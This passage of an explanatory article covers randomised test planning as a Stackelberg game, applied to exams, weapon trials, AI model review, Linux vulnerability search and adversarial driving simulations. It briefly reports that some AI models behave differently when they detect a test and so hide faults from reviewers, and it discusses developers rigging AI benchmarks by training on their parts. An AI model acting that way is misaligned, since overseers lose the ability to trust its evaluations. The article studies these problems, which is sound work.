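Under the two-pair lottery, the test taker memorises questions 1 and 2 and either gets full marks or misses both. The average score is the same as with six pairs, so the two lotteries are equivalent in a scored exam. In a pass-or-fail exam, the two-pair lottery fails the test taker less often, because one miss is enough to fail and a second adds nothing.

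The tester therefore needs a probability for every possible exam, and Li and Conitzer prove that finding the best probabilities is NP-hard in general, as air marshal scheduling is. It remains NP-hard even if nobody can memorise anything and every type finds exactly two questions hard. Each question can then be drawn as a point, and each type as a line joining its two hard questions. An exam that fails everybody is a set of t points that touches every line, and deciding whether such a set exists is a standard NP-hard problem. The difficulty in this case comes from having to cover many different weaknesses with a few questions.

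Even for exams with two questions, a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every case would imply P = NP, because types with large memories have too many sets of answers to choose from. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time if both the exam length and the memory limit stay below fixed bounds. A weapon tester with 30 scenarios and three live trials has only 4,060 test plans to consider.

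An optimal one-question exam is easy to find whatever the memory limit. Some optimal strategy picks a subset of the questions and asks each with equal probability. Suppose type A finds questions 1, 2 and 3 hard, type B finds only questions 1 and 2 hard, and each can memorise one answer. The tester values catching the two types equally. If the tester asks questions 1 and 2 equally often, it catches half of each type. If it asks all three equally often, it catches two thirds of type A and one third of type B. The tester should therefore include question 3 if more than half of the test takers are type A and drop it if less than half are. No intermediate weight on question 3 does better than both options.

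This result assumes that the tester cares only about whether a test taker passes. When faults differ in value, as in the munition example, equal probabilities are generally wrong.

### What the experiments found

Li and Conitzer generated their test takers at random and gave every question a score of 1. They drew each type's memory limit between 1 and a chosen maximum, then drew its number of hard questions between that limit and twice the maximum. They ran the solvers on an ordinary desktop computer.

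For pass-or-fail exams with several questions, they compared their zero-sum linear program with DOBSS, the solver originally used for the Los Angeles airport schedules. DOBSS could take around 100 seconds with 12 questions, 8 types and two-question exams. The linear program took a few seconds at most with 35 questions, 100 types and three-question exams, although its running time rose quickly as memory limits and exams grew. The scored-exam program took a similar time with 175 questions, 500 types, 15-question exams and up to 15 memorised answers. For one-question exams, the fastest method treated memorising as a network-flow problem and easily handled thousands of questions.

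They also compared the optimal lottery with two simpler strategies. One was the strategy that would be best if nobody memorised anything, which did several times worse than the optimum. A tester who ignores preparation tends to keep asking the few most revealing questions, which test takers then memorise. A weapon tester makes the same mistake by always trying the most informative scenarios and letting the contractor find out which they are.

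The other strategy was to choose uniformly from the whole pool. When Li and Conitzer picked each type's hard questions at random, the optimal lottery's gain over uniform choice was mostly below 15%, though it reached about 40% when test takers could memorise only one answer. They then ranked the questions by difficulty, so that anyone who could answer a hard question could also answer every easier one. With 30 questions in the pool, three on the exam and up to three memorised answers, the gain rose to 240–340% for pass-or-fail exams and 420–480% for scored exams.

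Correlation raises the gain because it makes different test takers find the same questions hard. In these experiments, no type finds more than six questions hard. When each type's hard questions are scattered at random, almost every question catches somebody. When all types share the same difficulty ranking, only the six hardest of the 30 questions can catch anyone. The results below are for a scored exam, averaged over the types that Li and Conitzer's recipe generates.

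| How the tester picks three questions | Average questions missed |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from all 30 | 0.20 |
| Uniformly from the six hardest | 1.00 |
| Best lottery | 1.08 |

Choosing uniformly from the whole pool also gives 0.20 when the hard questions are scattered, so correlation does not change the baseline and improves only what a well-informed tester can achieve. Nearly all the improvement comes from discarding the questions that everybody can answer, and the remaining optimisation adds only 8%. A tester who knows roughly which questions are hard can therefore get most of the benefit without solving a game.

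The best lottery includes each of the five hardest questions with probability 0.6 and leaves out the sixth, which only the weakest test takers find hard. It includes the hardest question even though every type of test taker has reason to memorise it, because dropping it would let them memorise others instead. If the remaining four questions were each asked with probability 0.75, the average number missed would fall to 0.75.

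Weapon scenarios probably have some such order. A munition that finds its target under heavy jamming will usually find it under light jamming, so a light-jamming trial adds little to what the harder trial shows. But the order is only partial, since a munition that works under heavy jamming may still fail in smoke.

### A contractor with time for only a few scenarios

To apply the model to weapons, suppose a contractor knows all the scenarios that the test team might stage but can tune the munition for only a few of them. The scenarios are the questions, and the hard ones are those in which the munition fails without tuning. The memory limit is the number of scenarios the contractor has time to tune for. As with software retests, the test team draws its trials only after delivery. Li and Conitzer suggest a similar use for nuclear inspections, in which a state can clean up only some of its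 suspect sites and the inspectors can visit only some.

The earlier figures still apply with ten hard scenarios and time to tune for three. Two randomly chosen trials expose the lack of preparation 93% of the time if every trial reveals a fault that is present, and 82% of the time if each trial has only an 80% chance of revealing it.

These figures depend heavily on how much the contractor can prepare, which the tester may not know. With perfect detection, two random trials catch a contractor 78% of the time if it can tune for five of the ten scenarios, but only 20% of the time if it can tune for nine. Lengthening the list helps. If the range can stage 20 scenarios that are hard for the munition, and the contractor can still tune for only three, two random trials catch it 98% of the time, which is almost as good as adding a third trial with the original ten scenarios. The range must be able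 to stage each additional scenario, because a contractor will ignore any it knows are bluffs. Withholding test data, on which the Defense Department has its own rules, is another defence, and the exam model covers the protection that remains if that secrecy fails.

The model also requires the frequency of each type. Li and Conitzer assume that the tester has detailed statistics about test takers, which a large exam board might gather from past papers. A weapon programme has one contractor and one design, so its "types" are the engineers' guesses about where the munition is weak. Asking the contractor may not help, because a contractor whose answers determine the trials has a reason to steer them away from the munition's real weaknesses. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes a similar problem with exams. If a tester sets different exams for different types, test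 takers may misreport their type to get the exam they prefer.

### When preparation improves the weapon

The exam model treats preparation as a way of hiding ignorance, because a student who memorises an answer learns nothing else. Tuning a munition can hide weaknesses in the same way. If the contractor adjusts the software to the range's own jammer and decoys, the munition may pass the trial and then fail against an enemy's equipment. But the contractor may instead make the munition work properly under jamming, which is what the test team wants.

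If the preparation is genuine, the exam lottery can set the wrong priorities. Suppose there are two faults, one under jamming with a value of 10 and one in rain with a value of 5. The contractor can fix one, and the tester has one trial, which detects the remaining fault if it covers that fault's scenario. In a scored exam with these values as points, the tester's best strategy is to test jamming a third of the time and rain two thirds, because the contractor is more likely to have prepared for jamming.

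That lottery makes the contractor indifferent about which fault to fix. If it fixes the rain fault, the expected harm left in the fielded munition is 10 × 2/3, or 6.67. If it fixes the jamming fault, the expected harm is 1.67. If the probabilities are reversed, so that the tester tries jamming two thirds of the time, the expected harm is 3.33 whichever fault the contractor fixes. Priorities are reversed in the same way in search theory.

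The exam model also assumes that preparing for one question does not help with others. Tuning for one scenario may well improve others, and evidence from driving software suggests that this improvement is real but unreliable. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on pairs of simulated routes. One route in each pair used a type of scenario from the simulator's standard set, on which developers commonly train their models. The other changed a single feature, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. On average, the models lost 22.8% of their success rate on the altered routes.

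Most of the skill carried over to the altered scenarios, but the losses were very uneven. The four strongest models fell from near-perfect scores to zero when a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the road. These were research models in a simulator, and their developers had not set out to beat a known test, so the figures cannot be applied to a contractor's tuning. They do show that a tester should not assume preparation carries over either fully or not at all.

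Where carry-over is possible, a lottery may have a benefit that the exam model leaves out. Suppose the contractor can either guarantee success in three of ten scenarios by tuning for them, or spend the same money on a general improvement that gives the munition a 40% chance of working in each scenario, independently of the others. If the contractor knows which trial is coming, tuning is better because it guarantees a pass. If the team draws one trial at random, a tuned munition passes 30% of the time and a generally improved one 40%. With two random trials, the tuned munition passes both 7% of the time and the improved one 16%. Unpredictable trials can therefore reward a contractor for making the weapon better overall. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no experiment has tested it on contractors.

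Preparing for a known test can also weaken a system in other areas. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculate how many parts of a public AI benchmark a developer would have to train on to top its ranking. They assume that training a model on one part doesn't affect its performance on the rest, but acknowledge that in practice it may make the model worse at other tasks. If the same is true of weapons, a contractor that tunes for an announced jamming trial might pass it at the expense of the munition's performance in smoke, and a fixed test plan without a smoke trial would not detect this.

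Their results also suggest that how a tester combines results affects how much a model gains from preparation. On a benchmark with 57 subjects, the typical model would need training on 16 subjects to rank first by average score, but on about 44 to rank first by the average share of rivals it beats in each subject. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats the choice of evaluation rules as the leader's move in a Stackelberg game, with competing AI developers as the followers.

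A test team has a similar choice. If it averages results across trials, excellent results in a few scenarios the munition was tuned for can hide a failure in another. Requiring the munition to work in every trial prevents this, but one unlucky malfunction can then fail a sound design.

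## Testing AI models and operating systems with security games

People who test AI models and operating systems can run thousands of tests and adjust their approach as results come in, whereas a munition's tester may get only two live trials. Three works from 2026 use Stackelberg games to decide how to allocate that testing effort. Kim and colleagues propose an approach for AI models but offer no experiment or theorem. *VCAO*, by Suyash Mishra, reports an experiment on the Linux operating system. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan prove theorems about how much a defender should spend on testing an AI system when the attacker can see the investment.

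### Assigning reviewers to domains

No organisation can check everything a language model might be asked to do. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a game in which the targets are domains of use, such as coding, medicine and law, and the resources are reviewers, who may be human experts, weaker AI models or teams of AI agents. The follower is either an attacker who targets domains that get little review or a stand-in for uncertainty about where the model fails. The game only assigns reviewers to domains, and the reviewers then use their ordinary methods, such as red teaming (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave).

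Suppose a missed flaw causes a loss of 10 in medicine, 6 in law and 4 in coding. A human expert finds 90% of flaws in any domain, and a weaker AI model finds 50%. The best fixed assignment sends the expert to medicine and the AI model to law, which leaves coding unreviewed, with a loss of 4. Assigning them at random can lower the worst expected loss to 3.10. The expert reviews medicine 60% of the time, law 30% and coding 10%, the AI model reviews them 30%, 43% and 27% of the time, and the two never review the same domain at the same time.

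But as with the munition's simulation runs, a lottery adds little if each reviewer can divide a week among the domains. Kim and colleagues promised "strategically randomized audit policies" in an earlier version of their paper, but dropped the phrase from the conference version.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties, all of which a weapon tester would also face. One is deciding how much weight to give rare disasters. Suppose a missed coding flaw always causes 10 units of harm, while a missed medical flaw has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 and otherwise causes none. The average harm is 10 in both domains, so a game based on averages would send a single reviewer to each domain half the time. If the organisation gives disasters triple weight, the average for medicine rises to 30, and a reviewer who finds every flaw should go there 75% of the time. Someone has to choose that multiplier,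 and the 1% is no easier to establish. If the true rate were 3%, 100 missed medical flaws would still pass without a disaster about one time in twenty.

Live trials of a weapon provide far less evidence than that. A munition that hit the wrong vehicle in 78% of attacks in civilian traffic would still get through two trials without this error about one time in twenty. Two clean trials can show that a fault doesn't occur every time, but they are too few to measure how often a rare fault occurs.

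Reviewers also make different kinds of mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of flaws will jointly miss 16% if their mistakes are independent, but 40% if they always miss the same ones. Two copies of one AI model probably miss many of the same flaws. A tester who combines simulation with live trials also has to estimate how much their misses overlap, because the game requires a detection probability for every combination of methods.

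Some failures appear only when a task spans several domains. An AI agent that reads a patient's record and writes code to calculate a dose might fail even if it handles medicine and coding well separately. A munition might also work under jamming or smoke alone but fail under both at once. Forty conditions make 780 pairs, so six trials that each test one pair would cover less than 1% of them.

Records of real attacks are also scarce, which makes it hard to estimate what attackers want. Kim and colleagues note that some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. If a model hides a fault whenever it detects a test, reviewers will miss the fault in every domain, so reassigning them will not help.

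The proposal does not cover the case where one organisation must oversee many developers. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies a single leader facing several different followers, and distinguishes this setting from security games, where the cost of inspection does not rise with the number of attackers. A regulator checking ten developers' models, or a defence ministry with ten contractors, has to pay for ten sets of checks. Computing the leader's best commitment can also be hard, even with two followers.

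### Dividing a budget among tools and code

*VCAO* applies a security game to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The targets are files and functions, and the budget goes to automated tools. Some tools analyse code without running it, some run it on many unusual inputs (fuzzing), and others check for memory errors while it runs. The follower, who may be a well-resourced group, an opportunist or an insider, chooses a path through the code from an entry point to a goal, such as control of the machine.

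In each round, a solver adapted from DOBSS, the program that produced the first airport schedules, divides the budget among the targets. The tools run, and the system updates its estimate of the chance that each part of the code contains a vulnerability, then solves the game again. With 500 files, 50 attack paths and 3 attacker types, the solver takes less than five seconds. It drops low-scoring paths to keep the problem small, so its result gives no guarantee against an attacker who uses a dropped path.

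The munition's tester could update beliefs in the same way during simulation. Suppose the tester thinks jamming and civilian traffic each have a 30% chance of containing a fault, and that each run reveals a fault 30% of the time if there is one. With values of 10 and 8, the expected harm is 3 for jamming and 2.4 for traffic, so the first run goes to jamming. If it finds nothing, the chance of a jamming fault becomes

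(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) = 0.23.

The expected harm from jamming falls to 2.3, so the next run tests the traffic scenario. This makes sense only if the simulator can reproduce the fault. If it can't, every clean run wrongly lowers the tester's suspicion and shifts effort away from the scenario that needs a live trial.

The system in *VCAO* gives each target a share of the budget, which the tools then use, rather than drawing a test plan by lottery. The experiment can therefore provide evidence about choosing weights, but not about randomising.

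The model also uses these shares incorrectly. It defines a target's coverage as a fraction of the budget, then uses that fraction in the payoffs as if it were the probability of being tested. The payoffs therefore treat a file that gets 10% of the budget as equally well protected whether the budget is 10 hours or 100, although the paper's own model of fuzzing has detection rise with time. If an hour of fuzzing finds a fault with probability 0.1, the file's share gives a 10% chance of finding it under the smaller budget and a 65% chance under the larger one. A weapon tester who borrowed the solver would need to convert effort into detection probabilities before solving the game.

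### What the operating-system experiment measured

Mishra tested the system on 847 known vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2025, using older versions of five parts of the kernel. The main score is the total severity of the confirmed vulnerabilities divided by the budget. The table compares the full system with simpler methods.

| Method | Severity found per unit of budget | Hours to first confirmed find | False alarms among reports reaching people |
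|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget for each file | 0.31 | 14.2 | 42.7% |
| Frequently changed files first | 0.39 | 11.8 | 38.2% |
| Fuzzing only | 0.42 | 8.4 | 31.4% |
| Code reading only | 0.59 | 9.7 | 47.3% |
| AI agents without the game | 0.81 | 5.1 | 24.6% |
| Full system | 1.13 | 3.2 | 15.1% |

The full system scored 2.7 times as high as fuzzing alone, but most of that difference may come from its AI agents, multiple tools and verification stage rather than from the game. A more informative comparison replaces only the Stackelberg step with a standard rule that favours options that have worked well or have rarely been tried. The score then falls from 1.13 to 0.89, so the game adds about 27%. Turning off the belief updates has a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.78, which suggests that learning from earlier results contributed more than anticipating an attacker.

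The full system accounts for links between scenarios, which basic security games ignore. After each find, it uses part of a reserve budget on similar code, since the same mistake may occur there. Without this step, the score falls to 1.02. A weapon tester who finds that jamming confuses the navigation software might similarly check other scenarios that depend on that software.

*VCAO* also reports a 68% cut in false alarms compared with code reading alone, the worst method on this measure. The cut is 39% compared with the AI agents that did not use the game. Some of that reduction probably comes from the three verification checks, which a tester could use with any allocation.

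The reported 67.8% reduction in the attacker's payoff was calculated from the same kind of attack graph that the system uses to choose its allocation. The experiment had no attacker, so it did not measure a drop in attacks. The paper describes a live mode for finding new vulnerabilities in current code, but all of its results come from replaying known ones. The language model's training data may have included some of these, which would give the model an advantage over the conventional tools and a smaller one over the other AI agents.

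Replaying old faults would still be a good way to try out these methods on weapons. A ministry could take an early version of a munition's software, hide the list of faults engineers later found, and see how quickly different allocations of tests would reveal them in simulation. This would require good records of past faults and a simulator that can reproduce them, and it would count only the faults that somebody eventually found.

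### How many rounds are enough

The operating-system study depends on being able to test repeatedly. Majumdar and Chavan calculate how long testing must continue to clear a finite list of vulnerabilities. They assume that testers have some minimum chance of finding each remaining vulnerability in every round, that engineers repair whatever testers report, and that later changes do not undo earlier repairs.

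If there are N vulnerabilities and each round has at least a probability e of finding any given one, then the probability that a given vulnerability survives t rounds is at most (1 − e)^t, and the probability that at least one survives is at most N(1 − e)^t. With 100 vulnerabilities and a 5% chance of finding each in a round, 180 rounds are enough to bring this below 1%. Running that many rounds is feasible in simulation but not with live munitions. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, reports that open-air ranges are limited in their ability to test long-range, networked attacks, so some live trials may be hard to stage even once.

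Repairs that remove a shared cause can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose 100 vulnerabilities have ten causes, with ten vulnerabilities each, and every round tests one of the 100 at random, including any already fixed. Fixing them all takes 519 rounds on average if each repair fixes only the vulnerability found, but 29 if it removes the cause. A tester with few trials may therefore gain more from investigating each fault thoroughly than from improving how the tests are randomised.

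The guarantee weakens if the list keeps growing, as it might when software updates add new functions or an enemy acquires new equipment. Testers may then find and repair each vulnerability eventually, but there may never be a time when none remain. A single update that reopens an old fault also breaks the assumption behind both results. Majumdar and Chavan therefore recommend regression tests built from past attacks, along with harmless inputs to check that the system has not learned to refuse everything.

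### When the attacker does not search

In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan examine how testing affects whether an attacker looks for a vulnerability at all. The defender first invests in automated testing, human red teaming and incident response. The attacker sees this investment and chooses how hard to search. The two then race to find the same vulnerability.

Let a be the attacker's effort and r its productivity, so that the attacker finds the vulnerability at rate ra. Automated testing and red teaming together find it at rate m. In the model, both sides have exponential waiting times, so their chance of success in the next hour does not depend on how long they have already searched. The attacker then finds the vulnerability first with probability ra/(ra + m).

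If the attacker wins, it gains g per unit of time until the defender repairs the damage. Incident response sets the repair rate, μ, so repair takes 1/μ on average. Effort costs the attacker k per unit, paid in advance. Its expected profit is

(g/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ka.

When a is very small, the chance of winning is close to ra/m. The first bit of effort therefore earns gr/(mμ) per unit and costs k. Each further unit earns less, because the attacker's chance of winning is already higher and cannot exceed 1. If the first bit is unprofitable, no amount of searching is profitable. The attacker therefore stays away exactly when

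mμ ≥ gr/k.

The defender can reach this threshold by finding vulnerabilities faster, repairing break-ins faster, or both. Suppose g is 4 and r, k, m and μ are all 1. The threshold is then 4, and the defender can deter the attacker by raising m to 4 or by raising both m and μ to 2.

Deterrence is therefore a separate benefit of testing. The next table changes only the discovery rate, which is higher, and compares an attacker who keeps searching with the original effort to one who adjusts that effort in response.

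| Defender's discovery rate | Chance of a break-in, effort stays at 1 | Attacker's best effort | Chance of a break-in, attacker responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

At a discovery rate of 4, finding faults would lower the chance of a break-in from 0.50 to 0.20 if the attacker kept searching. Deterrence then lowers it to zero because the attacker stops searching.

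But more testing can also increase the number of attempts. If the defender raises a very low discovery rate from 0.25 to 1, the attacker's best effort rises from 0.75 to 1 as it tries to keep up. The chance of a break-in still falls, from 0.75 to 0.50. A defender who judged the programme by the number of attempts would wrongly conclude that it had made things worse.

The defender can also do better by tolerating some break-ins than by deterring the attacker completely. Suppose a break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time, and the expected loss with no extra investment is 4. Raising the discovery rate by one costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by one costs 2. Deterring the attacker completely costs at least 3.43. The defender does better by spending 1.40, mostly on repair, and accepting an expected loss of 1.63, for a total of 3.03. The attacker still gets in a third of the time. If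 raising the discovery rate by one cost 1 or less, full deterrence would be best.

These results are theorems about the model. Majumdar and Chavan also ran numerical experiments, but they invented the parameters and drew the waiting times from the model, so the experiments confirm the formulas but don't show that attackers behave this way. The model also treats automated testing and human red teaming as interchangeable, so a defender who follows it buys whichever is cheaper per unit of discovery. In practice, each may find faults the other misses, a possibility their earlier theorem about combining methods allows for.

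### Deterring an enemy from attacking a weapon

The race fits a weapon already in service better than one awaiting approval, because an enemy that has met or captured the munition can look for faults while the owner's engineers keep testing. Repair may be slow, however, because an update has to reach every munition in the field. If an enemy needs to exploit a fault only once, for example to turn one attack against a civilian convoy, repairing the fault afterwards does not reduce the enemy's gain. Only finding the fault first can deter that enemy, so the repair rate drops out of the condition, which becomes m ≥ Gr/k, where G is the one-off gain.

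Testing before the munition enters service can also deter the enemy in a simpler way. The earlier example had five scenarios and two live trials, each with an 80% chance of revealing a fault that is present. Suppose now that each scenario has a 50% chance of containing a fault, that the enemy gains whatever the tester loses, and that preparing to exploit any one scenario reduces the enemy's payoff by 2.

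The earlier lottery left a residual loss of 3.74 in each of the four covered scenarios if a fault was present. With a 50% chance of a fault, the enemy expects to gain 1.87 from each of these scenarios and 1 from low cloud. Both are less than the 2 needed to make preparation worthwhile, so an enemy that knows the coverage probabilities does not prepare for any of them. Under the fixed plan that tests jamming and traffic, it expects to gain 3 from the lost data link, so it prepares for that scenario. No other fixed plan deters it, because each leaves out at least one of the three most valuable scenarios.

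| What the enemy believes | Expected harm, fixed plan | Expected harm, lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the munition | 1 | 1.87 |
| The fixed plan, or the lottery's coverage probabilities | 3 | 0 |
| The fixed plan, or the pair the lottery drew | 3 | 3.77 |

The tester therefore gains by publishing the coverage probabilities, as long as the draw stays secret. In the earlier zero-sum game, publishing them made no difference, because the enemy lost nothing by attacking and so always attacked somewhere. An enemy that wrongly thinks nobody tested the munition is not deterred. It prepares for jamming, where the fixed plan happens to offer more protection.

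The lottery's benefit depends on the enemy's preparation costs. If they are below 1.87, the enemy attacks despite the lottery, and if they are above 3, the fixed plan also deters the enemy. An enemy that already owns jammers may have almost no extra cost. The tester would also need to estimate gains and costs on a common scale, which is harder for a war than for a company's computer system.

The enemy must also believe what the tester publishes. A ministry has a reason to exaggerate its testing, so an announcement may need support from an independent body or from a long record of published results. DOT&E published annual reports on US weapons for 25 years, but on 30 July 2026 it removed the links to them, according to POGO, a watchdog group. The Defense Department said this would strengthen operational security. The files were still on its website on 17 August.

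The department has some reason for concern, because reports that describe particular weaknesses could well help an enemy choose its target. Deterrence only requires publishing how much testing takes place and how it is divided among scenarios. But members of Congress point out in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that the law requires an unclassified version of the annual report. The reports that DOT&E removed were all already unclassified.

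Meanwhile, information suggesting weaker testing remains public. According to the letter, the number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173, and its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of that oversight. The military services may still be running as many trials as before, but an enemy that reads about the cuts and finds no test reports has reason to suspect that they are running fewer, and that searching for faults has become more worthwhile.

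## Driving-scenario search: a failure process in the follower's place

Weather and civilian traffic do not respond to the tester, so they fit the follower's role less naturally than an enemy or a contractor does. Engineers who test automated cars face the same mismatch, since few crashes are deliberate. Some assume a hostile opponent anyway, and use a search algorithm to control another car and try to make the tested car fail.

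### Games against nature

In decision theory, a game against nature is a choice whose outcome depends on unknown conditions. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares several rules for making such choices by the basic principles behind them. One of the best known is maximin, which the mathematician Abraham Wald introduced around 1940. It picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The tester's minimax strategy applies the same rule to losses.

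Sniedovich notes in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that experts still disagree about how to make these choices. An example from that tutorial, with averages added, shows the difficulty. Higher payoffs are better.

| Option | Payoffs in five scenarios | Worst payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 4, 6, 9 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 8, 9, 7, 1, 2 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 3, 7, 5 | 3 | 6.2 |

Option 1 is the maximin choice. Option 3 has a higher payoff in three of the five scenarios and a higher average payoff, but its worst payoff is one point lower. Someone who thought the scenarios equally likely would choose option 3.

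For the munition with two live trials, the minimax lottery has a worst expected loss of 3.12. That limit holds however often failures arise in each scenario, because an average of the scenarios' residual losses cannot exceed the largest. A tester can therefore put the weather in the follower's place without believing that it has aims, but it would be a mistake to treat the follower's best response as a forecast. The weather cannot exploit a leaked draw or be deterred by testing.

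Nature can also stand for ordinary chance. *Play to Test* (Blass, Gurevich and colleagues, 2005) treats software testing as a game against nature in which the tester tries to steer a program into a particular state. One of its methods comes from the theory of Markov decision processes, where each of nature's moves has a known probability. A weapon tester who has reliable frequencies for nature's moves should treat nature this way too.

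### A car that blocks a lane change

Wang, Ma and Lai (2026), in *Generating Test Cases for Autonomous Vehicles With Controllable Levels of Difficulty*, simulate a car trying to change lanes while a car behind it in the other lane gets in the way, and model the encounter as a Stackelberg game. The tested car leads by committing to a lane change and an acceleration, and the rear car responds with the acceleration that is best for it. The tester sets how hard the rear car tries but is not a player in the game.

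That setting is a number from 0 to 50 called aggressiveness. The rear car gains points for blocking and delaying the lane change, and loses many points if the cars collide. Higher aggressiveness increases the reward for blocking and reduces the penalty for letting the tested car through. At each step, the rear car calculates where each possible acceleration would put it one step later and picks the acceleration with the highest payoff.

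Wang and colleagues tried two versions of aggressiveness. In the first, a higher setting makes the rear car accelerate harder to obstruct the tested car. In the second, a higher setting makes the rear car start interfering from further away, 70 metres at the highest setting and 20 at the lowest. They ran 100 simulations at each of 11 settings for each version.

As aggressiveness rose, the tested car completed fewer lane changes and took longer over those it completed. The rear car's payoff also rose, but this is weak evidence that it had become better at blocking, because under the main payoff formula a rear car that drove exactly the same way would score more at a higher aggressiveness setting.

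Every failure was a timeout, because the tested car avoided unsafe manoeuvres and waited until the simulation ended if it found no safe gap. Aggressiveness therefore controls how hard it is to change lanes, but the results do not show that it makes collisions more likely. The difference between failing at a task and causing harm also matters for weapons, since a munition might abandon its attack when the data link drops, or it might attack the wrong vehicle and possibly kill someone.

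All the reported runs also began with both cars at 30 km/h and the rear car 10 metres behind, which is close enough for it to interfere at every setting of the second version. The distance at which interference starts could therefore matter only if the gap widened. Some of the effect may come from a penalty for mismatched speeds, which also grows with aggressiveness. The aggressiveness scale is not tied to how real drivers behave, so a failure at a setting of 40 is not evidence of how often the car will meet such a driver.

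Niu and colleagues' Stackelberg Driver Model (2023) also has the automated car lead and the surrounding traffic follow. But it is meant to improve the car, whose driving policy changes as the traffic finds new ways to challenge it. Wang and colleagues vary the opponent instead, which is more useful for testing a finished system.

### When the hostile car leads

In *Video2Track*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reverse the roles and use real cars on a test track. The hostile car is the leader, and the follower is a simple model of how the tested car will respond, since the testers cannot see inside its software. A computer uses this model to plan the hostile car's path, then revises the plan as it receives the cars' positions.

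The tester chooses the type of encounter, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, and a target time gap. The gap is the difference between the times at which the two cars should reach the point where their paths cross. For left turns with targets of 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, the smallest gap averaged 2.24, 3.19, 3.54 and 5.09 seconds over five runs each.

Tian and colleagues also compared their method with a hostile car that follows a preset speed profile and with TroubleMaker, an earlier Stackelberg method. The table gives the average smallest gap in seconds.

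| Method | Car cuts in | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Preset speed | 2.64 | 2.54 |
| TroubleMaker | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| Video2Track | 0.48 | 0.84 |

An opponent that adapts can create much tighter encounters than one that follows a script. The experiment did not measure whether these encounters revealed more faults.

To keep the encounters realistic, the calculation penalises the hostile car for straying from a reference path, which the system generates to match an interaction in a video of real traffic. Giving more weight to hostility brought the gap closer to its target at first, but increasing the weight further moved the gap away again while the car's accelerations kept growing.

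### Two levels for a weapon

A weapon tester could combine such a search with the lottery. At the upper level, the tester allocates live trials among families of scenarios, such as jamming with decoys or smoke over the target. Scenarios within a family differ in details such as jammer power or decoy spacing. At the lower level, a search algorithm uses simulation to find the scenario in each family where the munition performs worst. If the lottery picks that family, the test team stages that scenario. There appears to be no published trial of this arrangement on a weapon.

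Wang and colleagues warn that randomly generated traffic produces many trivial cases, and *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) makes the same criticism. The arrangement avoids this common weakness of random testing because the lottery chooses only the family, and the search chooses the conditions within it.

The quality of the search affects the detection chance and therefore the value of the lottery. Suppose the test team staged a random version of each scenario, and a trial found the fault only 30% of the time. Even a guaranteed jamming trial would then leave an expected loss of 7, so no lottery could do better than always testing jamming and traffic. If the search raised the detection chance to 80%, the expected loss would be 6 for the fixed plan and 3.74 for the best lottery, as in the worked case.

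*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method that could serve at the lower level. It searches a simulation for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure, and improves by trial and error. It does not need access to the system's internals, which would help a test team whose contractor keeps the software secret. Lee used it to find the most likely near-collisions for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, and could help testers check whether an update has made a munition worse.

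The search can also find failures caused by errors in the simulator. If the simulated munition fails only because the simulator gets the physics of jamming wrong, the live trial will not reproduce the failure, and the team will have used up one of its two munitions. Engineers should therefore check that they can explain a simulated failure before paying to stage it.

The tester must also decide how difficult to make each live trial. Wang and colleagues could run 1,100 simulations to see how performance changed with one version of aggressiveness, but two live trials are too few to show such a relationship. A failure against a jammer far stronger than any the enemy owns reveals little about how the munition would perform in use, as does a success against a very weak one.

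### Failures that no design could avoid

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that Lee's method tends to find failures that no system could avoid, and to keep finding the same kinds. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) narrows the search further, to avoidable collisions for which the tested car is responsible when judged against a reference driver. Without retraining, the method worked on recorded traffic from city streets, Chinese highways and German roundabouts.

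A weapon tester needs a similar restriction. If a jammer is so powerful that no affordable receiver could work near it, a trial will reveal a fault that engineers cannot repair, though the result may still persuade commanders not to use the munition there. Engineers could limit the search in advance, for example to jammers no stronger than the strongest the enemy is known to have.

Lee's method partly avoids far-fetched situations because it searches for likely failures instead of the worst ones. But it requires a probability for each disturbance in the simulation. If nobody knows how often the munition will meet a certain kind of decoy, the tester has to guess that probability or go back to preparing for the worst.

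### The price of assuming an opponent

Assuming hostility makes most sense when nobody trusts the frequencies and a rare failure could be very severe. It can be wasteful when the tester knows that some situations will not occur. Suppose the munition will be used only where nobody has jammers, and failures are equally likely in the other four scenarios. The lottery then leaves an average loss of 2.84, while always testing the traffic and lost-link scenarios leaves 1.50. About a third of the lottery's trials test for jamming, which the munition will not face.

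Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, find a similar conflict between preparing for chance and preparing for a strategic opponent. A defender facing chance events should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources proportionally.

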